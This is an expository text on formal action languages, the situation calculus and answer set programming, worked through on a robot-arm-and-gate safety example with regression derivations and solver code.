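Laws in the action language BC can have ordinary premises, which must be established first, and justifications, which need only be consistent with everything else. Ordinary premises prevent circular support, and justifications express defaults, including inertia. Lee and colleagues use BC to describe a leaking container that holds ten units and loses three per step unless someone fills it. For a container that starts full and is refilled at time 3, a solver returned the amounts 10, 7, 4, 1, 10, 7, 4, 1, 0 and 0. The language B has no natural way to describe such a container, because the level would stay constant by inertia.

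Babb and Lee designed BC+ to cover nearly everything in these languages, along with constructs from modern answer set programming. For example, it supports counting, so one can state that a robot with g grippers moves at most g blocks at a time. Babb and Lee also show how to translate BC, and the part of C+ in which every law has a simple conclusion, into BC+ without changing the transition system.

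Inclezan and Gelfond (2015), in *Modular Action Language ALM*, point out that earlier action languages worked well for small and medium-sized systems but offered no way to organize a large body of knowledge. ALM addresses this by dividing a description into a theory, whose modules contain general laws about kinds of things, and a structure, which lists the particular objects. New kinds of action can be defined as special cases of old ones, so carrying can be defined as a kind of moving and inherit its laws. For a factory with twenty cells, an author could write one module about arms and gates, test it separately, and list the twenty cells in the structure. A mistake in the module would affect all twenty cells but need only one correction. Inclezan and Gelfond tested an earlier version of ALM on a description of biological cell division, as part of a project to answer science questions automatically.

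The languages differ most on four points that matter to a safety check:

| Language | Inertia | Values of a fluent | Circular static laws | Restrictions on simultaneous actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | built in | true or false | cannot support themselves | no special statement |
| AL | built in | true or false | cannot support themselves | can forbid a combination |
| C | optional | true or false | can support themselves | can forbid a combination or require one |
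| C+ | optional | any finite set | can support themselves | as in C |
| BC | optional | any finite set | cannot, with ordinary premises | can forbid a combination |
| BC+ | optional | any finite set | cannot, with ordinary premises | as in C, and can limit the number |
| ALM | built in | many values, or undefined | cannot support themselves | can forbid a combination or require one |

### Two actions at once

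So far, only one thing has happened at a time in the cell. In C, an action is a set of elementary actions that occur together in one step, including the empty set, in which none occurs. The elementary actions start, stop, openGate and closeGate give sixteen possible sets.

Let us remove the interlock law and return to the cell with two executability conditions, which also restores the unsafe state to the graph:

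    impossible start if Open
    impossible openGate if Running

These conditions make the cell safe as long as only one action can happen at a time.

Suppose the gate is closed and the arm is stopped, and in a single step the controller starts the arm and a visitor opens the gate. Both conditions concern the state before the step, so start is possible because the gate is closed, and openGate is possible because the arm is stopped. The direct effects, Running and Open, do not contradict each other, so the cell reaches the unsafe state.

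A check that applies actions one at a time cannot find this path, however many steps it covers, because the second action is impossible whether start comes before openGate or after it. In a real cell, the two actions can happen at the same time, because a lock that responds to the arm's motion needs a moment to engage and a visitor may already be pulling the gate.

In C, the following statement forbids the pair:

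    nonexecutable start ∧ openGate

It abbreviates "caused False after start ∧ openGate". No state makes False true, so a step containing both actions has no resulting state. The equivalent in AL is "impossible start, openGate". Adding this statement to the two conditions makes the unsafe state unreachable again, even if other actions occur at the same time.

But the statement is a claim about the cell, and the distinction between laws and requirements applies to it too. It is accurate if some device prevents the two events from coinciding. If the author adds it only because the combination is dangerous, the cell will pass the check even though the visitor can still pull the gate at the wrong moment.

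A better response may be to change the machine. Suppose the controller has to lock the gate in one step before it can start the arm in a later one:

    lock causes Locked
    unlock causes ¬Locked
    impossible openGate if Locked
    impossible start if ¬Locked
    impossible start if Open
    impossible unlock if Running

A visitor can no longer open the gate in the step in which the arm starts, because the gate is already locked. The condition "impossible start if Open" is still necessary, since someone might open the gate in the step in which the lock engages. The description also still needs "nonexecutable start ∧ unlock", because if the controller unlocks the gate and starts the arm in the same step, a visitor can open the gate in the next step while the arm is running. The controller performs both of these actions, so its programmers can make sure that it never issues them together,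 whereas they cannot control what the visitor does.

Simultaneous actions can also contradict each other. If someone presses start and stop together, the effects are Running and ¬Running, and the step has no result. The real machine will do something, however, so the author should find out which button wins. If it is the stop button, one can write in C

    start ∧ ¬stop causes Running

and the arm then starts only if nobody presses stop in the same step. The interlock law creates a similar gap. With "¬Running if Open" and the original effect of start, the combination of start and openGate has no result, although in a real cell with an interlock the gate would open and the arm would stay still.

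Some machines require two actions to occur at the same time. For example, a press may start only while the operator holds down a second button, which keeps both hands away from the tool. One can write this rule as "nonexecutable start ∧ ¬holdButton". Babb and Lee note that BC's syntax does not allow such a rule, because its laws cannot include the condition that an action does not occur.

The number of combinations of simultaneous actions doubles with each elementary action, so twenty elementary actions give more than a million possible steps from a single state. An author can reduce this number by allowing at most two actions per step, but the check then misses any hazard that needs three at once.

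## The situation calculus: preconditions, successor state axioms and regression

The situation calculus describes the cell, including what its actions do, in sentences of classical logic. Checking whether a sequence of actions is safe means working out what follows from those sentences.

The constant S₀ stands for the initial situation, before any action occurs. The function do(a, s) gives the situation that results from doing action a in situation s. For example, do(openGate, do(start, S₀)) is the situation after the controller starts the arm and a visitor then opens the gate. Each fluent takes a situation as an argument, so Open(s) means the gate is open in s. Poss(a, s) means action a is possible in s.

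Because situations are histories, do(closeGate, do(openGate, S₀)) and S₀ are different situations, although the cell is in the same state in both. The cell has only four states, but the situations form an infinite tree rooted at S₀, with one branch per action at each situation.

Some branches of the tree describe histories that cannot happen. If a lock holds the gate shut while the arm runs, do(openGate, do(start, S₀)) is still a situation, and the axioms below still imply that the gate is open and the arm running in it. A safety claim must therefore cover only executable situations, in which every action was possible at the time it occurred:

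    for every s: Executable(s) → ¬(Open(s) ∧ Running(s))

### The parts of a basic action theory

A basic action theory is the standard form for such a description, and it has five parts:

- an initial description, which for the cell is ¬Open(S₀) ∧ ¬Running(S₀)
- a precondition axiom for each action, which states when the action is possible
- a successor state axiom for each fluent, which gives its value after any action
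- unique names axioms, which state that different names stand for different actions, such as openGate ≠ start
- foundational axioms about situations in general, which are the same for every domain

*Introduction to Situation Calculus* (Soutchanski, 2025) compares the foundational axioms to the Peano axioms for the natural numbers. S₀ corresponds to zero, but each situation has as many successors as there are actions. One of the foundational axioms is an induction principle, which can be used to prove that a property holds in every situation.

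For the cell with a lock and a controller that cannot start the arm while the gate is open, the precondition axioms are

    Poss(openGate, s) ↔ ¬Running(s)
    Poss(start, s) ↔ ¬Open(s)
    Poss(closeGate, s) ↔ True
    Poss(stop, s) ↔ True

The double arrows are a strong assumption. Listing necessary conditions for an action is easy, but one can conclude that the action is possible only if the list is complete. Soutchanski handles the qualification problem by ignoring "minor" obstacles and assuming that the axioms cover all the others.

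If a modeller omits the precondition axiom for openGate, the theory leaves open whether that action is ever possible, so it no longer implies that the cell is safe. In action languages with "executable" statements, the same omission can hide a hazard.

### Deriving a successor state axiom

The derivation begins with effect statements like those in the language A. For the gate, they are

    Open(do(openGate, s))
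    ¬Open(do(closeGate, s))

The first step is to rewrite them as statements about an arbitrary action a:

    a = openGate → Open(do(a, s))
    a = closeGate → ¬Open(do(a, s))

These formulas do not yet say what happens to the gate when someone starts the arm. The second step is to assume that they list every way in which the gate can open or close. If the gate was closed before an action and is open after it, the action must have been openGate. If it was open and is now closed, the action must have been closeGate:

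    ¬Open(s) ∧ Open(do(a, s)) → a = openGate
    Open(s) ∧ ¬Open(do(a, s)) → a = closeGate

Together, these four formulas are equivalent to a single successor state axiom, and the same steps give one for the arm:

    Open(do(a, s)) ↔ a = openGate ∨ (Open(s) ∧ a ≠ closeGate)
    Running(do(a, s)) ↔ a = start ∨ (Running(s) ∧ a ≠ stop)

The gate is open after an action if the action opened it, or if it was already open and the action did not close it. The general form matches the formula for the language A:

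    F(do(a, s)) ↔ γ⁺(a, s) ∨ (F(s) ∧ ¬γ⁻(a, s))

Here γ⁺ and γ⁻ are the conditions under which the action a makes the fluent F true and false, respectively, and the derivation requires that they never both hold.

This solves the frame problem because the variable a ranges over all actions. The axiom for Open implies that start doesn't change whether the gate is open, even though the axiom doesn't mention start. This inference requires the unique names axioms, since otherwise start and openGate might be two names for one action. Soutchanski counts up to 2·F·A explicit frame axioms for F fluents and A actions, because each action may need two axioms per fluent, one for the fluent staying true and one for it staying false. Reiter's method needs only F + A axioms, apart from the unique names axioms. For ten actions and twenty fluents, that is 30 axioms instead of up to 400.

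The assumption in the second step is a claim about the factory. If a forklift can also knock the gate open, the axiom for Open is false and needs "a = forkliftHit" on its right-hand side. Adding Open(do(forkliftHit, s)) as a separate sentence instead would make the theory contradictory. The old axiom implies that a forklift hit leaves the gate as it was, so the two sentences together imply that the gate was open in every situation, which contradicts the initial description. In classical logic, a contradictory theory implies everything, including that the cell is safe.

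Keeping to the standard form prevents this. Soutchanski reports a theorem of Pirri and Reiter that a basic action theory is consistent if and only if its initial description and unique names axioms are consistent together.

### Regression

Regression turns a question about the situation after a sequence of actions into a question about the initial situation, S₀. Starting from the last action, one replaces each fluent with the right-hand side of its successor state axiom and each Poss with the right-hand side of its precondition axiom, substitutes the specific action, and simplifies. The replacement does not change "and", "not" or the quantifiers. Each round removes one do, and the procedure stops when S₀ is the only situation left in the formula.

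Take the safety condition ¬(Open ∧ Running) and the action openGate. The successor state axioms give

    Open(do(openGate, s)) ↔ openGate = openGate ∨ (Open(s) ∧ openGate ≠ closeGate)
    Running(do(openGate, s)) ↔ openGate = start ∨ (Running(s) ∧ openGate ≠ stop)

The first right-hand side is true because openGate equals itself. In the second, openGate = start is false and openGate ≠ stop is true, which leaves Running(s). The safety condition becomes ¬(True ∧ Running(s)), or simply

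    ¬Running(s)

Opening the gate therefore leads to a safe situation exactly when the arm is not running beforehand. For start, Running becomes True and Open becomes Open(s), so the condition on the earlier situation is

    ¬Open(s)

For closeGate and stop the result is True, since neither can leave the cell unsafe.

The results for openGate and start are the same as their precondition axioms. The lock and the controller's rule therefore block every action that would make the cell unsafe, and no others. *Two Constraint Compilation Methods for Lifted Planning* (Mantenoglou, Bonassi and colleagues, 2025) uses the same calculation, regression, to build safety requirements into a planning problem so that an ordinary planner can solve it.

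For a longer sequence, one repeats the procedure for each action, starting with the last. To check whether the cell is safe after start and then openGate, one first regresses through openGate, which gives ¬Running(do(start, S₀)). Regressing this through start gives ¬True, which is False, so the sequence ends in an unsafe state whatever is true in S₀.

The sequence must also be executable, which requires Poss(start, S₀) and Poss(openGate, do(start, S₀)). With the lock, the second condition regresses to False, so the sequence cannot occur. Without the lock, openGate is always possible, and the only remaining condition is ¬Open(S₀). The initial description contains ¬Open(S₀), so the hazard can occur.

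Soutchanski applies the same test to a database of student records, in which a student can drop a course only while enrolled in it. If Bill registers for a course once and then drops it twice, the precondition of the second drop regresses to False, so the database can reject the whole sequence before carrying out any of it.

Derived fluents have definitions instead of successor state axioms. For example, if a warning lamp is defined to be lit exactly when the arm is running, one can replace Lamp with Running before regressing. *Logical Regression for Planning with Axioms* (2026) also relies on the fact that a formula with derived fluents can always be rewritten in terms of the basic ones.

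### What the regression theorem guarantees

By the regression theorem, a basic action theory implies a sentence W exactly when the initial description and the unique names axioms imply the regressed version of W. Regression is therefore sound and complete with respect to the theory. After regression, one can check the result without the successor state axioms or the induction principle, which is the hardest axiom to automate.

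The theorem applies only to regressable sentences. *Obligation-Producing Actions* (2026) defines these as sentences that do not quantify over situations and in which every situation starts from S₀. For example, "The cell is safe after start and openGate" is regressable, but "The cell is safe in every executable situation" is not, because it gives no particular sequence of actions to work back through. Regression through a single action still helps prove the general claim by supplying the individual steps of an induction.

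Each replacement in regression can put several fluents in the place of one, so the formula may grow with every step. The remaining question about S₀ is in first-order logic, and no algorithm can answer every such question. It is trivial for the cell, which has only two fluents, neither of which takes objects as arguments. The alternative to regression is progression, which updates the initial description action by action. The updated description can also become large, a problem that *On the Size Complexity and Decidability of First-Order Progression* (2026) investigates.

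### Two roles for state constraints

A basic action theory cannot contain static laws, so its successor state axioms must already include every indirect effect. If an author wants to start from a constraint such as ¬(Open ∧ Running), someone has to decide how it affects the preconditions and effects of actions.

*State Constraints Revisited* (Lin and Reiter, 1994) distinguishes two roles for state constraints. A ramification constraint produces indirect effects, as when opening the gate stops the arm. A qualification constraint restricts when actions are possible, as the emperor's decree about yellow blocks does. The same formula can serve in either role, so the person writing the axioms has to specify which one is meant. *Reasoning About Actions* applies this distinction to the language A with a notation that marks each constraint's role.

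One can turn a qualification constraint into preconditions by regressing it through each action and adding the result to that action's precondition axiom. For ¬(Open ∧ Running), this gives exactly the axioms for the lock and the controller's rule, whether or not the factory has either device.

Such constraints make more sense in planning than in a safety check. *Planning with State Constraints* describes a robot that moves among objects under the constraint that no two objects, including the robot, may overlap. The model treats any action that would violate this constraint as impossible, so the planner avoids collisions, but a safety check based on the same model could never find one.

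A ramification constraint has to become part of the successor state axioms. *Compiling Causal Theories to Successor State Axioms and STRIPS-Like Systems* (Lin, 2011) describes a program that does this automatically. One example is a large C program, where changing the value stored at one pointer also changes the value of every other pointer to the same memory location. A single rule covers all these effects, which are too numerous to list by hand.

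Lin's rules work in one direction, like the static laws of B. For the interlock, the rule is that Open causes ¬Running. When someone opens the gate, the program first produces

    Running afterward ↔ Running before ∧ ¬(Open afterward)

This is not yet a successor state axiom, because the right-hand side mentions the later situation. But Open is certainly true afterward, so the formula reduces to "Running is false afterward". If start works only when the gate is closed, solving the formulas for all four actions gives

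    Running(do(a, s)) ↔ (a = start ∧ ¬Open(s)) ∨ (Running(s) ∧ a ≠ stop ∧ a ≠ openGate)

The method requires the author to write all preconditions explicitly, whereas in B static laws can imply some of them. The program also needs a finite list of objects, although Lin found that one can often generalize the result by replacing the names of particular objects with variables.

As in the language C, circular rules are a problem because the rule that p causes p allows a false fluent p to become true when nothing else causes it.

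### Situations and transition systems

For a small cell, the choice between an action language and the situation calculus hardly matters. The differences show up when the objects are not known in advance. De Giacomo, Lespérance and Patrizi (2015), in *Bounded Situation Calculus Action Theories*, describe a warehouse with a shipping dock and k storage locations, where a robot moves items around. An item can arrive when the dock is empty and that item is not already in the warehouse:

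    Poss(arrive(x), s) ↔ ¬∃y At(y, ShipDock, s) ∧ ¬∃l At(x, l, s)

The variable x stands for any of infinitely many items, so the axiom covers deliveries that nobody has planned yet. Most action languages require a finite list of fluents, so the modeller would have to fix the items beforehand. This generality usually makes questions about all future situations undecidable, but they are decidable for the warehouse because it never holds more than k + 1 items at once.

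Classical logic also makes it easy to leave facts open. *Abstracting Situation Calculus Action Theories* (Banihashemi, De Giacomo and Lespérance, 2024) gives a delivery example in which priority shipments may not take a certain route, and the initial description does not specify whether shipment 123 has priority. The theory then implies neither that the shipment can take the route nor that it cannot. Failing to prove that a system is safe therefore does not prove that it is unsafe. An action description, by contrast, defines one graph, and queries express any uncertainty about the current state.

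The contrast between histories and states is easy to exaggerate. In a 1997 exchange in the Electronic News Journal on Reasoning about Actions and Change, a reply to Reiter pointed out that languages in the A family have histories too, and that some of these languages are fully first-order. But in the situation calculus, sentences can refer to histories and quantify over them as objects, which is also useful for robot programming languages such as Golog.

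The two approaches agree where they overlap. *Soundness and Completeness Theorems for Three Formalizations of Action* (Kartha, 1993) translates A into the formalisms of Pednault, Reiter and Baker. It shows that the translations are sound, meaning that whatever follows from the translation also follows from the original description in A, and complete, meaning the reverse. An engineer can therefore describe the cell in A and use regression to answer questions about it. In Reiter's formalism, "start causes Running if ¬Open" becomes the condition a = start ∧ ¬Open(s) in the successor state axiom for Running. Kartha's theorems concern the original A of 1993. Under the later definition, one would also need precondition axioms that exclude actions with contradictory effects.

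The agreement does not extend to everything in B and C. Basic action theories can handle fluents without inertia. For a gate that swings shut by itself, one simply writes Open(do(a, s)) ↔ a = openGate. But three features have no direct counterpart:

| Feature of B or C | What one can do in a basic action theory |
|---|---|
| static laws | compile them into successor state axioms, if they are not circular |
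| actions with several possible results | add an unknown fluent, or a separate action for each result |
| simultaneous actions | add a new action for each combination |

The third gap matters most for the cell. The function do adds one action at a time, so the theory with the lock and the controller's rule leaves out the hazard of a simultaneous start and opening, and it implies that the cell is safe. The modeller has to think of this hazard and add an action such as startAndOpen to include it.

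*Reformulating the Situation Calculus and the Event Calculus in the General Theory* (Lee and Palla, 2014) connects the situation calculus to answer set programming. Lee and Palla kept the effect statements but replaced the successor state axioms with two general rules of inertia, one for true fluents and one for false ones. They proved that this gives the same results as Reiter's axioms, provided that no action makes a fluent both true and false. Someone modelling a system therefore does not need to derive a successor state axiom for each fluent, and a solver can do the reasoning if the number of objects and the length of the histories are finite.

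## Translating an action description into an answer set program

One can compute paths through the cell's transition system by translating the action description into an answer set program and giving it to a solver. The translation is mechanical, and most statements become a single rule with time as an extra argument. Each solution of the program corresponds to one path.

### Rules and answer sets

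A rule has the form

    h :- l₁, …, lₘ, not lₘ₊₁, …, not lₙ.

The part before ":-" is the head and the part after it is the body. The head h and each l are literals, which are atoms such as "open" or their negations, such as "-open". Balduccini, Gelfond and Nogueira, in *Answer Set Based Design of Knowledge Systems*, read such a rule as an instruction to a rational reasoner to believe h if it believes l₁ to lₘ and has no reason to believe any of lₘ₊₁ to lₙ. A rule with an empty body is a fact.

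The minus sign is classical negation, so "-open" means the gate is not open. The word "not" is default negation, so "not open" is true whenever the rules cannot derive "open". If the gate sensor is broken and neither "open" nor "-open" can be derived, the rule "permitStart :- not open" permits the arm to start. The rule "permitStart :- -open" does not, because it requires evidence that the gate is closed.

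Constraints and choice rules are also useful. A constraint has no head and eliminates every solution in which its body is true, so ":- open, running." excludes solutions in which the gate is open while the arm is running. A choice rule has its head in braces. For example, "{open}." lets a solution include "open" or leave it out, and "{start; stop} 1." lets it include at most one of the two atoms.

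The solutions are called answer sets. If a program contains no "not", its answer set is the smallest set of literals that contains the head of every rule whose body the set satisfies. If that set is contradictory or violates a constraint, the program has no answer set. If the program does contain "not", we take a candidate set X, delete every rule whose body contains "not L" for some L in X, and then delete the remaining "not" conditions from the other rules. The resulting program is called the reduct, and X is an answer set of the original program if it is the answer set of the reduct.

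Here is an example with three rules:

    open :- not -open.
    -open :- not open.
    lamp :- open.

The candidate {open, lamp} is an answer set. The reduct omits the second rule, because its body contains "not open" and "open" is in the candidate. The first rule loses its condition and becomes the fact "open", and the third rule is unchanged. The smallest set that satisfies this reduct is {open, lamp}, which is the candidate itself. The same steps show that {-open} is also an answer set, but {-open, lamp} is not, because its reduct cannot derive "lamp".

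Since an answer set must be the smallest set of its kind, literals cannot support each other in a circle. With only the rules "power1 :- power2" and "power2 :- power1", the answer set is empty and neither relay has power, as in the language B.

Rules can also contain variables, which begin with a capital letter and stand for every possible value. Finding answer sets therefore usually takes two stages, according to *Reconfigurable Action Theories* (2026), a paper on software harnesses for AI agents. The grounding stage replaces the variables with particular values, and the solving stage searches for answer sets. The solver clingo does both.

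### From statements to rules

In the translated program, each fluent has a time as its argument, so "open(2)" means that the gate is open at time 2. The atom "occurs(start,0)" means that the start action takes place between times 0 and 1. Each kind of statement then has its own kind of rule:

| Statement | Rule |
|---|---|
| openGate causes Open | open(T+1) :- occurs(openGate,T). |
| start causes Running if ¬Open | running(T+1) :- occurs(start,T), -open(T). |
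| ¬Running if Open | -running(T) :- open(T). |
| impossible openGate if Running | :- occurs(openGate,T), running(T). |
| inertia for an open gate | open(T+1) :- open(T), not -open(T+1). |
| the gate is closed at first | -open(0). |
| at most one action per step | {occurs(A,T) : action(A)} 1 :- T = 0..n-1. |

Balduccini and Gelfond translate the language AL in essentially this way. The rule for a direct effect connects two consecutive times, while the rule for a static law has the same time on both sides, so an indirect effect appears in the same step as its cause. Under the inertia rules, an open gate stays open unless there is a reason to conclude that it is closed. Each fluent needs two inertia rules, one for each truth value.

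Here is the whole program for the cell with the interlock, which cuts the arm's power when the gate is open. The constant n is the number of steps, and text after a percent sign is a comment.

    #const n = 2.
    action(start; stop; openGate; closeGate).

    % direct effects
    open(T+1) :- occurs(openGate,T).
    -open(T+1) :- occurs(closeGate,T).
    running(T+1) :- occurs(start,T), -open(T).
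    -running(T+1) :- occurs(stop,T).

    % interlock
    -running(T) :- open(T).

% inertia
    open(T+1) :- open(T), not -open(T+1), T < n.
    -open(T+1) :- -open(T), not open(T+1), T < n.
    running(T+1) :- running(T), not -running(T+1), T < n.
    -running(T+1) :- -running(T), not running(T+1), T < n.

    % initial state
    -open(0).
    -running(0).

    % choice of actions
    {occurs(A,T) : action(A)} 1 :- T = 0..n-1.

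In each step, one of the four actions occurs or none does. Every choice has exactly one result, so with two steps the program has 5 × 5 = 25 answer sets. Without the number 1 in the last line, several actions could also occur in the same step.

Consider the answer set in which the controller starts the arm and a visitor then opens the gate. Apart from the list of actions, it contains

    occurs(start,0), occurs(openGate,1)
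    -open(0), -running(0)
    -open(1), running(1)
    open(2), -running(2)

To check it, one forms the reduct. The four inertia rules have eight instances, two for each rule, and these four remain:

    -open(1) :- -open(0).
    running(1) :- running(0).
    open(2) :- open(1).
    -running(2) :- -running(1).

We now derive the literals again from the initial state and the two chosen actions. The start action gives "running(1)", because the gate is closed at time 0. The first inertia rule gives "-open(1)". The visitor's action gives "open(2)", and the interlock then gives "-running(2)". The other three inertia rules have false bodies and add nothing. The result is the set we began with, so it is an answer set.

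If the candidate had contained "running(2)" instead of "-running(2)", the reduct would have kept the rule "running(2) :- running(1)". The arm would then be both running by inertia and stopped by the interlock, and this contradiction rules out the candidate.

### Why answer sets match paths

Balduccini and Gelfond prove that this correspondence holds for every action description in AL. Their theorem is about a program that includes a record of observations and of the actions that occurred. If the record gives the initial value of every fluent, the program's answer sets are exactly the paths in the transition system that fit the record. If a choice rule replaces the recorded actions, the program covers all sequences of the chosen length.

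The core of the proof concerns a single step. In B and AL, an action A can lead from s to s′ if

s′ = Cn(E(A, s) ∪ (s ∩ s′)).

The reduct reproduces each part of this equation. The rules for direct effects produce E(A, s). An inertia rule for a literal L remains in the reduct exactly when L is in s′, and its body is true exactly when L is in s, so together the inertia rules produce s ∩ s′. The rules for static laws add the consequences, as Cn does. Both definitions require s′ to be the smallest set obtained in this way. The result extends to longer paths by induction.

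The initial values must also form a state. If they describe an open gate and a running arm, they contradict the interlock rule and the program has no answer set. This result is correct because no path in the graph begins there, but someone looking for a hazard could mistake it for evidence that the system is safe. Checking that the program has answer sets before searching for ones that contain an unsafe state helps avoid this mistake.

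### Three ways to lose a path

Suppose the cell has no interlock, so a visitor can enter while the arm is running. Suppose also that the author forgets the inertia rule that keeps the arm running. After start and openGate, the answer set contains "running(1)" and "open(2)", but neither "running(2)" nor "-running(2)". A search for a time when the gate is open and the arm is running then finds nothing. A constraint that requires every fluent to have a value doesn't help, because it eliminates the whole sequence. If the author instead lets "running" be true or false at every step, the arm can start by itself, which causes false alarms.

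An incomplete initial state has a similar effect. Suppose that nobody knows whether the arm is running at the start of a shift, and the author simply leaves out "-running(0)". A visitor who opens the gate may be walking in on a running arm, but the program cannot derive "running(1)" and reports no hazard. Balduccini and Gelfond solve this with a pair of rules for each fluent, which they call awareness axioms:

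    running(0) :- not -running(0).
    -running(0) :- not running(0).

Some answer sets now begin with the arm running and others with it stopped, so the search finds the hazard. Balduccini and Gelfond prove that with these rules, answer sets again match paths even when the record leaves some initial values unknown.

The third mistake is to write a static law as a constraint, such as replacing "-running(T) :- open(T)" in the interlock program with ":- open(T), running(T)". The constraint can only eliminate solutions, while the original rule can also derive that the arm stops. If a visitor opens the gate while the arm is running, inertia now keeps the arm running, and the constraint eliminates the sequence. Of the 25 answer sets, 24 remain, and the missing one is the sequence we traced above. As a result, nobody in the model can open the gate while the arm is running.

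An example from Lifschitz and Turner makes the loss more obvious. Putting an object in water makes it wet, and they treat the wetness as an indirect effect, using the law that anything in water is wet. Writing that law as a constraint instead makes it impossible to put a dry object in water.

### The translations of C, BC and BC+

Lifschitz and Turner translate a static law of C, "caused F if G", into a rule whose body doesn't require G to be derived, only that nothing contradict it. For the interlock, this gives

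    -running(T) :- not -open(T).

A condition in the "after" part of a law, which concerns the earlier state, becomes an ordinary condition. The law "caused Running if Running after Running" therefore becomes

    running(T+1) :- not -running(T+1), running(T).

This is the inertia rule from the AL program with its conditions in a different order. The translation also includes pairs of rules that allow each initial fluent and each action to be either true or false. An answer set is complete if it gives every atom a truth value. Lifschitz and Turner prove that the complete answer sets of the program for T steps are exactly the paths of length T. The theorem covers definite descriptions, in which each law has a single literal or False as its conclusion.

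The difference in static laws explains why C and B disagree about circular laws. If Running and Moving each cause the other, the translation from C contains

    running(T) :- not -moving(T).
    moving(T) :- not -running(T).

If both fluents become true at time 1 in a candidate, the reduct turns both rules into facts at that time, so an arm at rest can start by itself. The B version, "running(T) :- moving(T)" and its reverse, doesn't allow this because each literal can be derived only from the other. Lifschitz and Turner show that one may replace "not -L" with "L" if the fluents can be ranked so that the law's conclusion ranks above L. For the interlock, Running can rank above Open, so both versions of the rule give the same paths. The arm's two laws allow no such ranking, because Running would have to rank above Moving and Moving above Running.

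Balduccini and Gelfond warn against a similar shortcut in AL, treating a law's conditions as satisfied unless one of them is known to be false. This adds a second default that can conflict with inertia.

Circular laws are another reason to extend the translation beyond definite descriptions. The recommended law for two names of the same fluent, "caused Running ↔ Moving", is not definite. *Representing Actions in Logic-Based Languages* (Yang 2014) extends the translation to such synonyms. They also occur when one action is a special case of another, as when "push" means "move by steady pressure".

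In BC, Lee, Lifschitz and Yang translate inertia for a fluent with several values, such as the arm's speed, into a choice rule, together with a constraint that it has exactly one value at each time:

    {speed(V,T+1)} :- speed(V,T), T < n.
    :- not 1 {speed(V,T) : value(V)} 1, T = 0..n.

The choice rule allows the arm to keep its old speed but does not require it. The constraint requires exactly one speed, so the arm loses its old speed if an action gives it a new one and keeps the old speed if nothing else provides one. A condition L after "ifcons" becomes the double negation "not not L", which tests whether L is in the answer set without helping to derive it.

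Babb and Lee translate BC+ into logical formulas under the same semantics. In both languages, the translation itself defines the transition system, with the solutions for zero steps as its states and the solutions for one step as its transitions. A single step therefore has no separate definition to be checked against. Both papers prove the remaining claim, that the solutions for m steps are exactly the chains of m transitions.

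The BC+ translation also leaves a fluent's initial value open unless the fluent is defined in terms of other fluents. Without this exception, a warning lamp defined as "lit when the arm is running" could be lit at time 0 while the arm is stationary.

### CCalc, Coala and Cplus2ASP

People rarely need to write these rules by hand. The oldest of the three main tools, the Causal Calculator (CCalc), translates definite C+ descriptions into propositional logic and calls a SAT solver rather than an answer set solver. A SAT solver is a program that looks for truth values that satisfy a formula.

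Lifschitz and Turner explain why this works for C. In their translation, every condition without "not" concerns an earlier time than the conclusion, so no literal can support itself. One can then collect all the rules for a literal into a single equivalence, a step called literal completion. For the gate in a cell without static laws, the result is

    open(t+1) ↔ openGate(t) ∨ (open(t+1) ∧ open(t))
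    ¬open(t+1) ↔ closeGate(t) ∨ (¬open(t+1) ∧ ¬open(t))

Together, these two formulas are equivalent to the successor state axiom for Open plus the condition that nobody opens and closes the gate in the same step.

Coala and Cplus2ASP translate action descriptions into answer set programs. Coala handles definite descriptions in C but lacks some features of C+, including multi-valued fluents. Babb and Lee (2013) present the second version of Cplus2ASP, which accepts CCalc's input language and also supports B and BC. They later extended it to BC+.

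When the number of steps needed is unknown, a tool has to try one number after another. Cplus2ASP divides the program into a part for the initial state, a part that it adds for each new step, and a query about the last step, which it replaces each time. It can then keep earlier work instead of starting again.

Babb and Lee compared the tools on an old dual-core computer. For the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with six disks and 64 steps, CCalc took about 33 minutes, Coala about 53 seconds in its fastest mode, and Cplus2ASP about 4 seconds. For a model of road traffic that Coala cannot express, CCalc took almost 15 minutes and Cplus2ASP 17 seconds. Coala and Cplus2ASP used the same solver, but Cplus2ASP was faster, mainly because its translation produced fewer rules. Yang used Cplus2ASP with BC to plan for mobile robots and for the Space Shuttle's valve system.

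### From the situation and event calculi

Lee and Palla's tool F2LP translates formulas of first-order logic into answer set programs. It accepts quantifiers and nested formulas, so a situation calculus theory can stay close to its original form. The translation cannot use every equivalence of classical logic, because in a program "p" makes p true, while "not not p" only requires that something else make it true.

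A solver cannot handle the infinite tree of situations, so Lee and Palla limit its depth:

    nesting(0,s0).
    nesting(L+1,do(A,S)) :- nesting(L,S), action(A), L < maxdepth.

They tested the method on Lin's suitcase, which springs open when both latches are up. With both latches initially down and a depth of 1, the solver found no way to open it. With a depth of 2, it found one answer set containing two plans, one for each order of flipping the latches. The translation of an action language would produce a separate answer set for each plan, because each answer set describes one path. Here a single answer set describes the whole tree, so one can compare different futures within it, but the program grows quickly. With the cell's four actions and a depth of 10, the tree has about 1.4 million situations, while the program for paths needs only eleven time points.

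In Reiter's version of a basic action theory, forgetting a precondition axiom only prevents a proof of safety. In Lee and Palla's version, which is an answer set program, "Poss" is true only where some rule derives it, so forgetting the rule for openGate makes the action impossible and hides every hazard that depends on it.

The event calculus, another logic for describing change, places events on a single timeline. Its formulas state which events happen and which fluents each event initiates or terminates. It relies on circumscription, which assumes that no events or effects occur beyond those the description requires. Lee and Palla prove that circumscription and the answer set approach give the same results for a large class of formulas that includes the event calculus. F2LP can therefore translate the event calculus too, as long as the set of objects is finite.

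The translation also handles some descriptions that an earlier tool, the DEC reasoner, could not. One example is the rule that when a person enters a room, whatever they are holding enters too, so one effect produces another. On three planning problems about animals and people in a zoo, F2LP with an answer set solver took between 29 seconds and three and a half minutes, while the DEC reasoner was still preparing the input for its SAT solver after two hours.

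## Searching for a path to an unsafe state

Each answer set of a translated action description is one path through the transition system. To find the paths that end in an accident, one gives the solver the unsafe condition as a goal:

    unsafe(T) :- open(T), running(T).
    :- not unsafe(n).

The constraint eliminates every answer set in which the cell is safe at the last step. Each remaining answer set is an accident sequence, with the actions in order and the state after each action. If no answer set remains, no sequence within the horizon n ends in the unsafe state.

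A robot's planner uses the same kind of constraint, but when actions have uncertain results, it needs a plan the robot can rely on. *Answer Set Planning* calls a plan "optimistic" if it reaches the goal in at least one possible outcome, which is not enough for the robot. A safety check should look for optimistic plans whose goal is an unsafe state, because one bad outcome is enough to injure someone.

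### A gate with an interlock that can break

Suppose that the interlock, which cuts the arm's power when the gate opens, can fail. The description needs a fluent Intact, an exogenous action breakInterlock and a weaker static law:

    breakInterlock causes ¬Intact
    ¬Running if Open, Intact
    start causes Running if ¬Open
    start causes Running if ¬Intact

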